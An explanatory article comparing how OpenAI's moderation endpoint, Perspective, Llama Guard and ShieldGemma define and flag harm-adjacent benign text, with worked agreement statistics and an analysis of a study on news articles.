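# How moderation APIs and guard models disagree on benign text about harmful subjects

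## The classifiers and how their disagreement is measured

Automated content moderation separates text that a website or AI product can safely show from text that needs blocking or review. It usually relies on a classifier, a program that takes in a text and returns a label or a score for how likely the label is to apply. Publishers run classifiers on readers' comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies.

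Much automated moderation uses two kinds of classifier, moderation APIs and guard models. A moderation API is a hosted service that takes text and returns scores or flags for unwanted content. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. Its weights are usually open, so anyone can download and run it. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, counting OpenAI's service and Perspective among the moderation APIs and describing guard models as monitors that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Both kinds of classifier label text according to a policy, which is a set of written definitions of what the classifier should flag.

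A great deal of ordinary writing is about harm. Harm-adjacent benign text describes, reports or explains harm without promoting it or helping anyone commit it. Four imagined texts show the range:

- The news report: a local paper reports that a man stabbed two passengers at a railway station, that one of them died, and that police have charged a suspect.
- The murder scene: in a crime novel, a woman kills her business partner with a kitchen knife, and the narrator describes the wound and the blood.
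- The clinician's questions: a doctor who is assessing suicide risk asks a patient, "Have you thought about ending your life? Have you thought about how you would do it?"
- The school lesson: a history worksheet quotes a racial slur from an old newspaper and has pupils explain how people used the word.

None of these texts would make it easier to hurt someone. Classifiers still flag texts like these, and they often disagree about which ones to flag.

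### What goes in and what comes out

In 2022, OpenAI opened its moderation endpoint, a web address to which developers' programs send material for checking. The service is free. Its users include Grammarly, which checks its writing assistant's output, and ElevenLabs, which scans content from its audio products (OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). A request contains text, an image or both. The response contains one overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories (such as violence, hate and self-harm, some with subcategories). Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers can also get these scores in the same request that generates a chatbot's answer.

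The score is the model's confidence that the text or image contains content of that category, not a measure of how severe the content is. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, includes a sample result for a single frame of a war film. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. Apart from being an image, the input is similar to the murder scene, and OpenAI presents the flag as normal operation. The guide also warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and it advises developers to use scores as signals for their own policy rather than block content automatically.

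The current model dates from September 2024, and OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, one of its general-purpose models. Developers access it under the name omni-moderation-latest; OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the date-stamped version. In late November 2026, OpenAI still listed omni-moderation-latest as the model to use, and its list of planned shutdowns that month included GPT-4o but not the moderation model. Comparisons from before September 2024 had to use older text-moderation models, which stopped working on October 27, 2025, according to toddviola (2025), a developer on the Drupal software project. Nobody can now rerun those comparisons on the same system.

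Jigsaw, a Google unit, built Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team to help websites keep online conversations civil, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. Perspective scores a comment on each attribute the user requests. The vendor profile *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)* lists toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack and profanity, and describes the score as the perceived impact a comment might have on a conversation. Perspective doesn't decide whether to flag a text, so users must choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as flagged. Newspaper articles and chapters of novels are quite different from the online comments Perspective was built to score.

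Perspective is still running in December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a problem for researchers, who had come to use the service as a measurement tool.

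Meta's researchers built Llama Guard for conversations between people and AI systems. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explained that they did not simply reuse the moderation APIs because those services did not separate the user's words from the AI's, enforced one fixed policy each, could not be retrained by outsiders, and ran on small models. The point about size no longer applies to OpenAI's endpoint. Llama Guard's input consists of the policy, written as a numbered list of categories, followed by the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user or the AI. Its output is the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories concerned. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the AI tells him to steal one from a zoo, which is unsafe as criminal planning. Researchers can use the probability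 that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word as a numerical score.

Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, appears to be the newest version. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, describes a 12-billion-parameter model that reads text and images and sorts unsafe material into 14 hazard categories. Given the question of how to make a bomb, it returns "unsafe" and S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, the documentation for a tool that runs many guard models, still covers version 3 and deliberately leaves out version 4. With either version, anyone checking the news report has to present it as a message to a chatbot or as a chatbot's reply.

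ShieldGemma, from Google, checks a text against one policy at a time. The *ShieldGemma model card* describes a prompt that tells the model it is a policy expert, then presents the text and a guideline, such as a ban on hate speech, and finally asks whether the text violates that guideline. The model answers "Yes" or "No". Google supplies guidelines for four types of harm (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), so checking a text against all four takes four runs. Users can also write their own guidelines.

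In practice users seldom need the written answer. Google's *shieldgemma-2b* page describes a scoring mode, in which the result is the probability that the next word would be "Yes" or "No". Mozilla.ai's *ShieldGemma* gives the arithmetic. Before it produces a word, a language model assigns every candidate a raw value. Call the values for the two answers z(Yes) and z(No). Then

probability of violation = exp(z(Yes)) / (exp(z(Yes)) + exp(z(No))).

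Equal values give 0.5, and if "Yes" leads by 1 the result is about 0.73. All other words drop out of the calculation.

ShieldGemma 1 is still the current version for text. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page lists it in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. ShieldGemma 2, which Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025) announced in *Safer and Multimodal* in March 2025, classifies images.

These outputs do not line up. A score of 0.8 from OpenAI is a confidence that the text belongs to a category, whereas 0.8 from Perspective concerns how a comment might strike other people in a discussion. Anyone who wants to compare the systems has to boil each output down to a single verdict. For APIs that score several categories, Inan and colleagues took the highest score as the score for the whole text:

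overall score = max(score 1, score 2, …, score n).

They did not check whether the category that produced that maximum matched the one in the correct answer. This is a sensible way to start a comparison, but it counts two systems as agreeing even if one flags the school lesson as hate and the other flags it as violence.

### Measures of error and of agreement

The simplest measure is the flag rate, the share of texts that a classifier flags. It is easy to compute because it doesn't require correct labels, but for the same reason it is easy to read too much into.

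Most other measures depend on reference labels, the judgements that a study treats as correct. Suppose a test set has 200 texts labelled harmful and 800 labelled benign, and a classifier flags 160 of the harmful texts and 80 of the benign ones. Its flag rate is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. Its recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign texts that it flags, is 80 out of 800, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are labelled harmful, is 160 out of 240, or 67%.

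Precision depends on the share of texts that are harmful, even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. On a site where only 20 texts in 1,000 are harmful, the same classifier would flag about 16 of those along with 98 benign ones, and its precision would fall to 14%. Most flags can therefore be wrong even when the false-positive rate looks small.

Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 score of 61% on its in-house English test of AI outputs. Since F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, these figures imply a precision of roughly 55%. This estimate is rough because Meta averages over 13 categories, but it suggests that Meta had labelled a substantial share of the flagged outputs safe.

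Most of these measures are not useful on a test set made up entirely of benign texts. Recall is undefined because there are no harmful texts, and precision is zero as soon as the classifier flags anything. The false-positive rate is still useful, and here it equals the flag rate.

None of this shows whether two classifiers flag the same texts. The table shows one way that two classifiers, A and B, could each flag 20 of the same 100 benign texts about harmful subjects.

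| | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 0 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 20 | 60 |

A and B have the same flag rate and the same false-positive rate, but they have no flagged texts in common. A might have flagged news reports and crime fiction, and B clinical questions and lessons about slurs. Both rates would be unchanged if A and B flagged exactly the same 20 texts. In general, if A's flag rate is a, B's is b, and a + b is at most 100%, the share of texts on which they disagree can be anywhere from |a − b| to a + b, which here is 0% to 40%. If a study publishes only flag rates, readers can't tell where in that range the disagreement falls.

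Cohen's kappa deals with this by measuring agreement between two classifiers after subtracting what their flag rates would produce by chance. Write p for the share of texts on which they agree, and e for the share on which they would agree if each scattered its flags at random. Then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e).

A kappa of 1 means that the two classifiers agree on every text, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. In the table, A and B agree on the 60 texts that neither flags, so p is 0.60. Chance alone would give 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25, which is worse than chance, even though 60% agreement would have sounded respectable if reported by itself.

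Kappa can also mislead, because it can be low when two classifiers differ only in their thresholds. Suppose A flags 30 of the 100 texts and B flags 10, all of which A also flags. The classifiers could be ranking the texts in the same order, with B using a higher threshold. They agree on 80 texts, against 66 expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.41. A low kappa may therefore mean that two classifiers react to different things, or that they are nearly the same but have different thresholds.

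### Mistake or different question

None of these numbers resolves the main problem, which is whether two classifiers differ on a text because one of them made a mistake or because their developers built them to detect different things.

OpenAI's violence category covers content that depicts death or injury, while Llama Guard's category for violent crimes covers content that enables, encourages or endorses them. If OpenAI flagged the news report and Llama Guard labeled it "safe", both would be correct. OpenAI also has a category for speakers who express an intention to harm themselves. The clinician expresses no such intention, so flagging the clinician's questions under that category would be an error by OpenAI's own definition. A low Perspective score on the same questions would mean little because, as Inan and colleagues point out, Perspective has no category for self-harm.

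Meta leaves competing models out of its results for Llama Guard 4 because, it says, they typically follow other policies and so can't be compared directly. Inan and colleagues add that even two systems with exactly matching categories could draw the line between allowed and forbidden text in different places. That seems right, but a developer could use the same argument to attribute any embarrassing flag to policy. The only way to test that explanation is to compare the flagged text with the wording of the policy.

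## What each classifier is told to flag

Two policies can cover the same kind of harm but have different triggers, the conditions a text must meet before a label applies. A text meets a depiction trigger if it shows or describes the harm, and a facilitation trigger only if it encourages, endorses or enables the harm. OpenAI's violence category has a depiction trigger and Llama Guard's violent crimes category has a facilitation trigger, so the two can disagree about a news report that describes violence and each be correct under its own policy.

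The table gives the current definitions for five kinds of content. OpenAI's wording comes from its developer guide, Llama Guard 3's from Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, and ShieldGemma's guidelines from Google's model card. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's card for Llama Guard 4, has the same definitions as the Llama Guard 3 card. Quotation marks enclose the developers' own words.

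| | OpenAI | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | ShieldGemma | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | "depicts death, violence, or physical injury" | "enable, encourage, or endorse" violent crimes | Content that harms oneself or others | Threats |
| Self-harm | "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm | Same guideline as violence | No category |
| Sexual content | "meant to arouse sexual excitement" | "contain erotica" | Sexually explicit material | No main attribute |
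| Hate | "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" | "demean or dehumanize people" | Content that targets identity, such as racial slurs | Identity attacks |
| Specialised advice | No category | "contain specialized financial, medical, or legal advice" | No guideline | No category |

Perspective fits the distinction between depiction and facilitation badly because its main attribute, toxicity, concerns how a comment comes across rather than its subject. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's early moderation model and compares it with Perspective. It quotes Perspective's definition, under which a comment is toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that other people would probably quit the conversation. This definition covers an obscene complaint about parking but not polite instructions for making a poison.

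The comparison also suggests how much definitions matter. Markov and colleagues scored the systems by AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall in one number, where 1 is perfect. On texts labelled for violence under OpenAI's policy, OpenAI's model scored 0.74 and Perspective 0.52. On online comments that Jigsaw had labelled as threats, Perspective scored 0.75 and OpenAI's model 0.61, even though OpenAI had trained its model on half of Jigsaw's training data. Each system did better on its own developer's labels, which did not surprise Markov and colleagues. They cautioned that OpenAI's categories matched Jigsaw's threat label only approximately.

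### Violence

OpenAI's current definition of violence does not depend on a text's purpose or its attitude toward the violence. Read literally, it covers war reporting, most crime novels and coroners' findings. The graphic violence subcategory adds only that the detail must be graphic.

The definition was narrower in 2022. Markov and colleagues divided content that "depicts or shows support for physical violence" into levels. They classed extremely graphic violence, threats and support for violence as undesired, and "neutral depictions of contextualized violence" as acceptable. OpenAI also released 1,680 labelled test texts that year. The accompanying notes, *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), define violence as content that "promotes or glorifies violence" or celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others. Neither definition covers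 the news report about the stabbing.

The current wording was probably in use by September 2023. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which presents a large dataset of real chatbot conversations, includes a prompt that asks a language model to sort messages into moderation categories. The prompt's definition of violence matches OpenAI's current one, and its definition of hate includes OpenAI's odd remark that hateful content about chess players counts as harassment, so the researchers almost certainly copied the definitions from OpenAI. OpenAI has also loosened its definition of graphic violence. The 2022 version required "serious physical injury" or some other violence in "extreme graphic detail", and OpenAI has since removed the words "serious" and "extreme".

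Neither OpenAI's guide nor its June 2026 document for developers explains the change. OpenAI may have decided to flag more, or it may have corrected a description that never matched what the classifier did. The exemption for neutral depictions might still be in the instructions OpenAI gives its annotators, since OpenAI still refers readers to the 2022 paper for details of annotation. The war-film frame in the developer guide is evidence against this, because OpenAI flags it as violent but not graphic and mentions no exemption for fiction.

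Some researchers still describe OpenAI's policy in the old terms. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which introduces a multilingual moderation classifier, lists OpenAI's violence category as "Violent content glorifying suffering". *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing language models, uses OpenAI's 2022 test texts as prompts and OpenAI's moderation endpoint to judge the answers. It describes violence as material that supports or glorifies violent actions. This fits the test texts, but it would lead a reader to expect the endpoint to ignore a neutral account of a stabbing, and OpenAI's published definition no longer supports that expectation.

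Meta's definition of violent crimes for Llama Guard covers text that enables, encourages or endorses them, and gives a long list of examples, including terrorism, murder, kidnapping and animal abuse. A text that mentions murder without doing any of those three things falls outside the definition. Meta uses the same three verbs for non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm.

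Those verbs don't always appear in the model's input. In the example prompt in Meta's *Llama Guard 3*, a guide to formatting inputs, the policy is just a list of category names, such as "Violent Crimes". That name also fits the stabbing report, so with this prompt the model has to rely on training to apply the facilitation trigger. By contrast, the prompt for the first Llama Guard, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, expressly permitted information on violence and discussion of "historical events involving violence".

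Google gave ShieldGemma no guideline for violence in general. The closest is the one on dangerous content, which covers material that facilitates harm, such as help with getting or building firearms and explosives, promotion of terrorism, and instructions for suicide. The harassment guideline also covers physical threats and malicious remarks about victims of violence. A plain news report of violence breaks neither guideline.

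Matching categories by name hides these differences. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium that develops shared tests for AI, pairs OpenAI's violence category with its own category for violent crimes. Llama Guard 3's policy follows the MLCommons categories, so a study that relied on this pairing would treat OpenAI and Llama Guard as detecting the same thing. *LionGuard 2* matches categories more carefully, putting OpenAI's violence category under violence but another policy's "Violent Crimes" category under misconduct.

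### Self-harm

OpenAI's moderation API has three self-harm categories. The main category covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which can include a memoir about an eating disorder. The intent subcategory covers speakers who say they are harming themselves or plan to, as in "I'm going to cut myself tonight", even if they don't encourage anyone else to do so. The instructions subcategory covers text that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it. A developer who looks only at the overall flag can't tell whether the text is a memoir, a statement of intent or a set of instructions.

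In 2022, OpenAI described its main self-harm category in three different ways. In their paper, Markov and colleagues counted text as self-harm content only if it contained a graphic description of self-harm or showed support for it. The notes to the test texts used today's wording, which includes content that "depicts" self-harm. The endpoint's announcement, OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, mentioned only content that "promotes self-harm". A restrained account of a suicide attempt meets only the definition in the notes.

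Llama Guard 3 and 4 have a facilitation trigger for self-harm, so both the memoir and the restrained account should pass. The first Llama Guard also had a much stricter rule, which is not in Meta's definition for Llama Guard 3 and 4. If a person expressed or implied an intent to harm themselves, Inan and colleagues counted any response without links to health resources as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". A clinician whose patient has just hinted at suicide might ask, "Have you thought about how you would do it?" This question is a normal part of assessing risk, but it would break the rule if it were entered into Llama Guard as the AI's response. The rule makes more sense for a chatbot, which can't examine a patient, than for a transcript of a consultation.

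### Sexual content

OpenAI defines sexual content as text that is meant to arouse or that promotes sexual services, excluding sex education and wellness. This is the only current OpenAI definition that explicitly exempts educational text. In 2022, Markov and colleagues defined the category more broadly, as content that depicts explicit or implicit sexual behaviour, but exempted medical and educational material.

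Llama Guard's category for sexual content covers erotica, so it should also exclude a biology textbook. Its category for sex-related crimes covers, as usual, text that facilitates them, so an article about a rape trial should pass.

Llama Guard's category for child sexual exploitation covers responses that "contain, describe, enable, encourage, or endorse" the sexual abuse of children. A newspaper report of an abuse trial describes that abuse, so on a literal reading Llama Guard should flag it. OpenAI's nearest category covers sexual content that includes someone under 18. If "sexual content" means the same there as in OpenAI's main category, the report falls outside it, because the reporter did not write it to arouse anyone. Llama Guard's definition is broader than OpenAI's on this subject, whereas OpenAI's is broader on violence.

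### Hate

Hate is difficult to classify because people quote it. A teacher who quotes a slur and a person who shouts it at a stranger both produce text that contains the slur. In 2022, Markov and colleagues exempted from their hate category neutral statements about a group's identity and "contextualized hate speech", such as a quotation that the writer comments on.

The notes to OpenAI's test texts gave a shorter definition, which OpenAI still uses. It covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on characteristics such as race, religion and sexual orientation. The short definition does not mention quotation, but it coexisted with the exemption in 2022, so the omission does not mean that OpenAI abandoned the exemption. The case that an exemption survives is stronger for hate than for violence, where OpenAI rewrote the short definition itself.

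Meta's wording for slurs differed between documents about the first Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues counted statements that "contain slurs" as violations, so quoting a slur is enough. In the prompt, Meta wrote that text "should not use slurs" but allowed discussion of hate, so a historian could arguably quote a slur without violating the rule. For Llama Guard 3 and 4, Meta dropped the word "slurs" from the definition, which now covers responses that demean or dehumanise people because of characteristics such as race, disability or serious disease. Google's hate speech guideline for ShieldGemma still lists racial slurs as an example of banned content.

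### Categories that only some systems have

Llama Guard's category for specialised advice covers financial, medical and legal advice, and also statements that dangerous activities or objects are safe. Financial, medical or legal advice fits the category even if it is correct and harmless. A pharmacist's leaflet with the correct dose of a painkiller therefore fits, but it meets none of the 13 definitions in OpenAI's policy. Llama Guard's rule is useful to a company that does not want its chatbot to act as a doctor, but a flag under it is not evidence that the leaflet is dangerous.

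A few of Llama Guard's other categories depend on facts outside the text. Its defamation category covers statements that are "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Whether a crime report meets this definition can depend on whether it names the right suspect. Meta acknowledges that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and suggests using more complex systems where these categories matter.

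OpenAI's 2024 moderation model added two categories for illicit behaviour. One covers advice or instructions on how to commit illicit acts, and the other is a subcategory for cases that also refer to violence or getting a weapon. OpenAI's guide says the phrase "how to shoplift" would fit the first category, but this doesn't quite match the definition, because the phrase asks for instructions and doesn't give any. It is therefore unclear whether a headline such as "How thieves shoplift, and how shops can stop them" should count.

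A missing category can greatly affect a comparison. Inan and colleagues tested the first Llama Guard, OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective on prompts that Meta had labelled. For guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.80, against 0.04 for OpenAI and 0.05 for Perspective. For regulated or controlled substances, the figures were 0.94, 0.09 and 0.11. At the time, neither OpenAI's endpoint, which had 11 categories, nor Perspective had a category for weapons or drugs. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the two APIs detect what their developers built them to flag.

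Google's text moderation service scores ordinary subjects as well as abusive language. In the MLCommons comparison of policies, the service's categories include Insult, Profanity and Toxic, but also the topics Health, Religion & Belief, War & Conflict, Politics, Finance and Legal. MLCommons had no counterpart for these topics in its own list of hazards. A high score for Health on the clinician's questions, or for Politics on an election report, would be correct but would not mean the text was harmful.

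"Death, Harm & Tragedy" falls somewhere in between. MLCommons matches it to its own category for suicide and self-harm, but the name would also fit an obituary or a report on an earthquake. Topic scores are a particular problem for anyone who uses a system's highest category score as the score for the whole text, as Inan and colleagues did with other APIs. Applied to Google's service, this method could count a guide to income tax as unsafe because it scored highly for Finance.

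### Applying the policies by hand

The next table applies the definitions to the four imagined texts: the news report, the murder scene, the clinician's questions and the school lesson. The verdicts come from a plain reading of the policies, not from running the classifiers, and a real system may flag more or less than its policy says. "Flag" means that at least one category applies, and "open" means that the wording leaves this unclear. The first column uses the policy that Markov and colleagues published. The table omits Google's text moderation service because its topic scores are not verdicts.

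| | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, current | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | ShieldGemma | Perspective (toxicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | No flag | Flag (violence) | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Murder scene | Open (violence) | Flag (violence) | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Clinician's questions | No flag | Open (self-harm) | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| School lesson | No flag | Open (hate) | Open (hate) | Open (hate) | Open |

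The news report depicts a death and an injury, which is enough to meet OpenAI's current definition. It doesn't endorse the stabbing or help anyone repeat it, so neither Llama Guard nor ShieldGemma should flag it.

The murder scene gets the same verdicts under the current policies. Under OpenAI's 2022 policy, the verdict depends on how graphic the scene is. Markov and colleagues accepted neutral depictions but not extremely graphic ones, and they did not publish a rule for what counts as extremely graphic. They acknowledged that some sentences they would label as violent, such as "I will kill you", might be acceptable in fiction. Llama Guard's verdict would be debatable if the narrator approved of the murder, since Meta does not explain whether a character's endorsement counts as the text's.

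Only OpenAI's main self-harm category might cover the clinician's questions. Asking whether a patient has thought about suicide is a stretch as a depiction of suicide, although the word "depicts" is loose enough to allow the argument. The intent subcategory does not apply because the clinician isn't planning self-harm, and the instructions subcategory does not apply because the clinician asks about a method without supplying one. The questions also contain no medical advice for Llama Guard to flag.

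The school lesson is the hardest case, and OpenAI's 2022 policy is the only one in the table that settles it. The worksheet quotes an old newspaper that expressed hate and demeaned people, but it does so to have pupils examine what the newspaper did. The current definitions from OpenAI, Meta and Google do not specify whether the quoted text or the worksheet's use of it matters. ShieldGemma's guideline comes closest to requiring a flag because it explicitly lists racial slurs. Perspective's verdict depends on whether people would find the quotation disrespectful enough to leave a discussion, which is a poor fit for a worksheet that was not posted as a comment.

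Small edits would change some of these verdicts. If the reporter explained exactly how the attacker got his knife past station security, the article might begin to enable a similar crime, and Llama Guard might or might not flag it. If the clinician recommended a drug and a dose, Llama Guard should flag the text as specialised advice. OpenAI's current policy would treat the longer news report the same as the original, and it has no category for the clinician's recommendation.

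## News reports

Based only on their written definitions, OpenAI's endpoint should flag the report of the station stabbing and Llama Guard 3 should pass it. *Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested both classifiers on a large collection of real news articles, and OpenAI's endpoint flagged more of them.

The researchers scraped about 223,000 articles, published from 2013 to 2023, from the websites of five US outlets. The articles came from the general US news category, which includes crime reports alongside other national news. The researchers ran each full article through seven models. Two were dedicated classifiers, OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. The other five were general-purpose language models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, and Llama 3.1 from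 Meta. Nobody had labelled the articles as harmful or benign, so the study provides flag rates for news but no error rates.

The table shows how often OpenAI's endpoint flagged articles as violence. The last column multiplies the share by the number of articles.

| Outlet | Articles | Flagged as violence | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 30,600 | 38.15% | 11,700 |
| Fox News | 16,750 | 48.93% | 8,200 |
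| The Daily Beast | 14,400 | 47.80% | 6,900 |
| Newsweek | 57,650 | 20.46% | 11,800 |
| The Washington Times | 103,550 | 25.34% | 26,200 |

The endpoint flagged about 65,000 articles, or 29% of the collection. A news app that hid every flagged article would lose at least a fifth of Newsweek's articles and almost half of Fox's.

Most of these flags are probably correct under OpenAI's criteria, which cover text that depicts violence. If mainstream outlets rarely promote violence, nearly all of the flags would be false alarms for a developer who wanted to catch only text that promotes it.

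The differences between outlets are harder to interpret. Fox News and The Daily Beast have almost the same rate, although AlDahoul and colleagues place them at opposite ends of the political spectrum. The share of crime stories probably matters more than politics, but the researchers don't break the articles down by subject. For three of the outlets, most models' rates of sexual and violent content rose and fell together over the years. This suggests the models were responding to real changes in the news, although the yearly totals aren't enough to tell whether they flagged the same articles.

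### Agreement on Newsweek

OpenAI's endpoint flagged 20.80% of the Newsweek articles, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.04%. The two therefore disagreed on between 19.76% and 21.84% of the articles, a narrow range because Llama Guard flagged so few.

Agreement is highest if OpenAI's endpoint also flagged every article that Llama Guard did. The two then disagree on 20.80 − 1.04 = 19.76% of articles and agree on 80.24%. If they flagged none of the same articles, they disagree on 21.84% and agree on 78.16%.

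To get kappa, the agreement expected by chance is

e = 0.7920 × 0.9896 + 0.2080 × 0.0104 ≈ 0.786,

and the highest possible value is

kappa = (0.8024 − 0.7859) / (1 − 0.7859) ≈ 0.08.

The lowest is about −0.02, so even agreement of 80% is hardly better than chance.

This low ceiling comes entirely from the gap in flag rates, which different thresholds alone could produce. But the categories suggest that the classifiers also differ in what they look for. OpenAI's endpoint flagged about 11,800 Newsweek articles as violence, while Llama Guard flagged about 40 (0.07%). Roughly three-quarters of Llama Guard's flags were for defamation, which OpenAI's policy doesn't cover. Even when both flagged the same article, they may have done so for unrelated reasons.

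### Training or policy

AlDahoul and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's results to its training, which was mainly on conversations, and say it may lack exposure to the syntax and structure of articles. They judged its predictions on news to be inaccurate and left it out of the rest of their news analysis. However, they had no labels to measure its accuracy against and could see only that it flagged far less than the other models.

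Another explanation is that Llama Guard was following its policy, since a crime report doesn't normally meet a facilitation trigger. If so, flagging about 40 of 57,650 articles for violence could be close to correct. Like Meta's policy, the guard-model policy in *Aegis2.0* (2025) leaves room for this kind of text. It expressly allows discussion of violent historical events but forbids unpleasantly vivid description.

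The same paper includes tests on shorter texts that help separate the two explanations. The researchers gave both classifiers 850 article descriptions that came with labels for adult content, and several thousand tweets about physical violence. The table shows the share of each set that the classifiers flagged for any reason.

| Texts | OpenAI's endpoint | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsweek articles | 20.80% | 1.04% |
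| Tweets about physical violence | 77.05% | 10.54% |
| Descriptions labelled adult | 79.88% | 87.87% |
| Descriptions labelled non-adult | 0% | 0.20% |

The two policies are fairly close on sexual content, and the classifiers' results were also similar. Of the 512 non-adult descriptions, OpenAI's endpoint flagged none and Llama Guard flagged one. Of the 338 adult descriptions, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 270 and Llama Guard flagged 297. These counts put kappa between 0.71 and 0.93, depending on how much the classifiers' misses overlapped. On Newsweek, kappa could not exceed 0.08.

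Llama Guard caught more of the adult article descriptions than OpenAI's endpoint did, even though these descriptions aren't conversations either, so it can clearly still flag unfamiliar text. The near-perfect results on non-adult descriptions are less informative because the researchers don't report how many of them mention sex. Recipes and football reports would be much easier to classify correctly than sex education.

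The tweets came from a public collection of 39,650 tweets about gender-based violence, of which 15% were labelled "physical violence". OpenAI's endpoint flagged 75.40% of these as violence, while Llama Guard classed 89.46% as normal. AlDahoul and colleagues count the normal verdicts as misses, but the label records the type of violence, not the writer's attitude to it. A woman's account of a beating and a man's threat to beat her could both have this label. Only the threat plausibly violates Llama Guard's policy, whereas OpenAI's definition of violence covers at least the account.

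Results on another set of tweets support the policy explanation. When the researchers tested Llama Guard on tweets that human annotators had labelled as hate speech, it classed only 20.46% as normal. It therefore flagged about four in five of these tweets, but only about one in ten of the tweets about physical violence. A lack of training on text from outside conversations doesn't easily explain this difference, because both sets consisted of tweets. Llama Guard's policy does, because hate speech demeans people by its nature, while a tweet about violence may simply report it. However, the people who collected the hate speech set searched for words from a list of hateful terms, which probably made those tweets easier to detect.

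AlDahoul and colleagues also say that OpenAI's endpoint failed to detect sexual content in three of the outlets, and suggest that its training data may have differed from the articles. On Newsweek, it flagged 0.41% of articles as sexual, against 2.74% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's definition excludes a report on a rape trial, because such a report isn't meant to arouse anyone. GPT-4o was given only the word "sexual" in a list of categories, with no definition. Here too, what the researchers call a failure could result from a narrower policy.

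### What the policy explanation leaves unexplained

None of this proves that policy caused the gap on news. Llama Guard flagged about one tweet as violence for every 12 that OpenAI's endpoint flagged, but only about one Newsweek article for every 290. Policy might also explain why the gap is wider on news, since people post threats on social media and journalists rarely print threats as their own. But articles are much longer than tweets, and length alone can affect a verdict.

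Another complication is that the researchers presented the text differently to each system. OpenAI's endpoint received each text alone, while Llama Guard received it with a generic prompt, "Check if there is unsafe content in the following text". If this whole prompt went in as the user's message, Llama Guard was classifying a request to check an article, and that request is harmless whatever the article contains. The prompt evidently didn't prevent Llama Guard from flagging adult descriptions, but it could have a different effect on a full article.

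Models can also disagree under the same policy. Given identical prompts, GPT-4o classed 74.41% of the Newsweek articles as normal, while GPT-4o mini classed only 47.09% that way. Much of this difference came from the hate and harm categories. Their rates for violence were closer, at 9.82% for GPT-4o and 12.58% for GPT-4o mini. For the two Gemini models, the researchers used Google's safety filter, whose "dangerous" category includes violence. Gemini 1.5 Flash put 22.59% of articles in that category and Gemini 1.5 Pro put 12.08%. The choice of model therefore matters a good deal, but a gap of less than two to one is much smaller than the gap between OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard.

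Llama Guard 3's flag rate of 1% on Newsweek might partly reflect a general tendency to flag little, but that can't be the full explanation. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for automated moderators, the model missed 34.5% of harmful items. A classifier that flags very little will get most benign news right regardless of its content. However, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.81 for Llama Guard on the 1,680 test texts that OpenAI released in 2022. Since 522 of those texts counted as harmful, these figures imply that Llama Guard flagged about 45% of the whole set and 29% of the benign texts.

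The best test would be to run Llama Guard on the same articles twice, first with Meta's policy and then with OpenAI's definition of violence. If the second run produced many more violence flags, policy would be the likely cause. If the number stayed about the same, the cause would more likely be training or the length or format of the input. AlDahoul and colleagues propose splitting articles into shorter sections for Llama Guard. This would help test the effect of length, but it wouldn't settle whether a section that merely describes a murder should be flagged.

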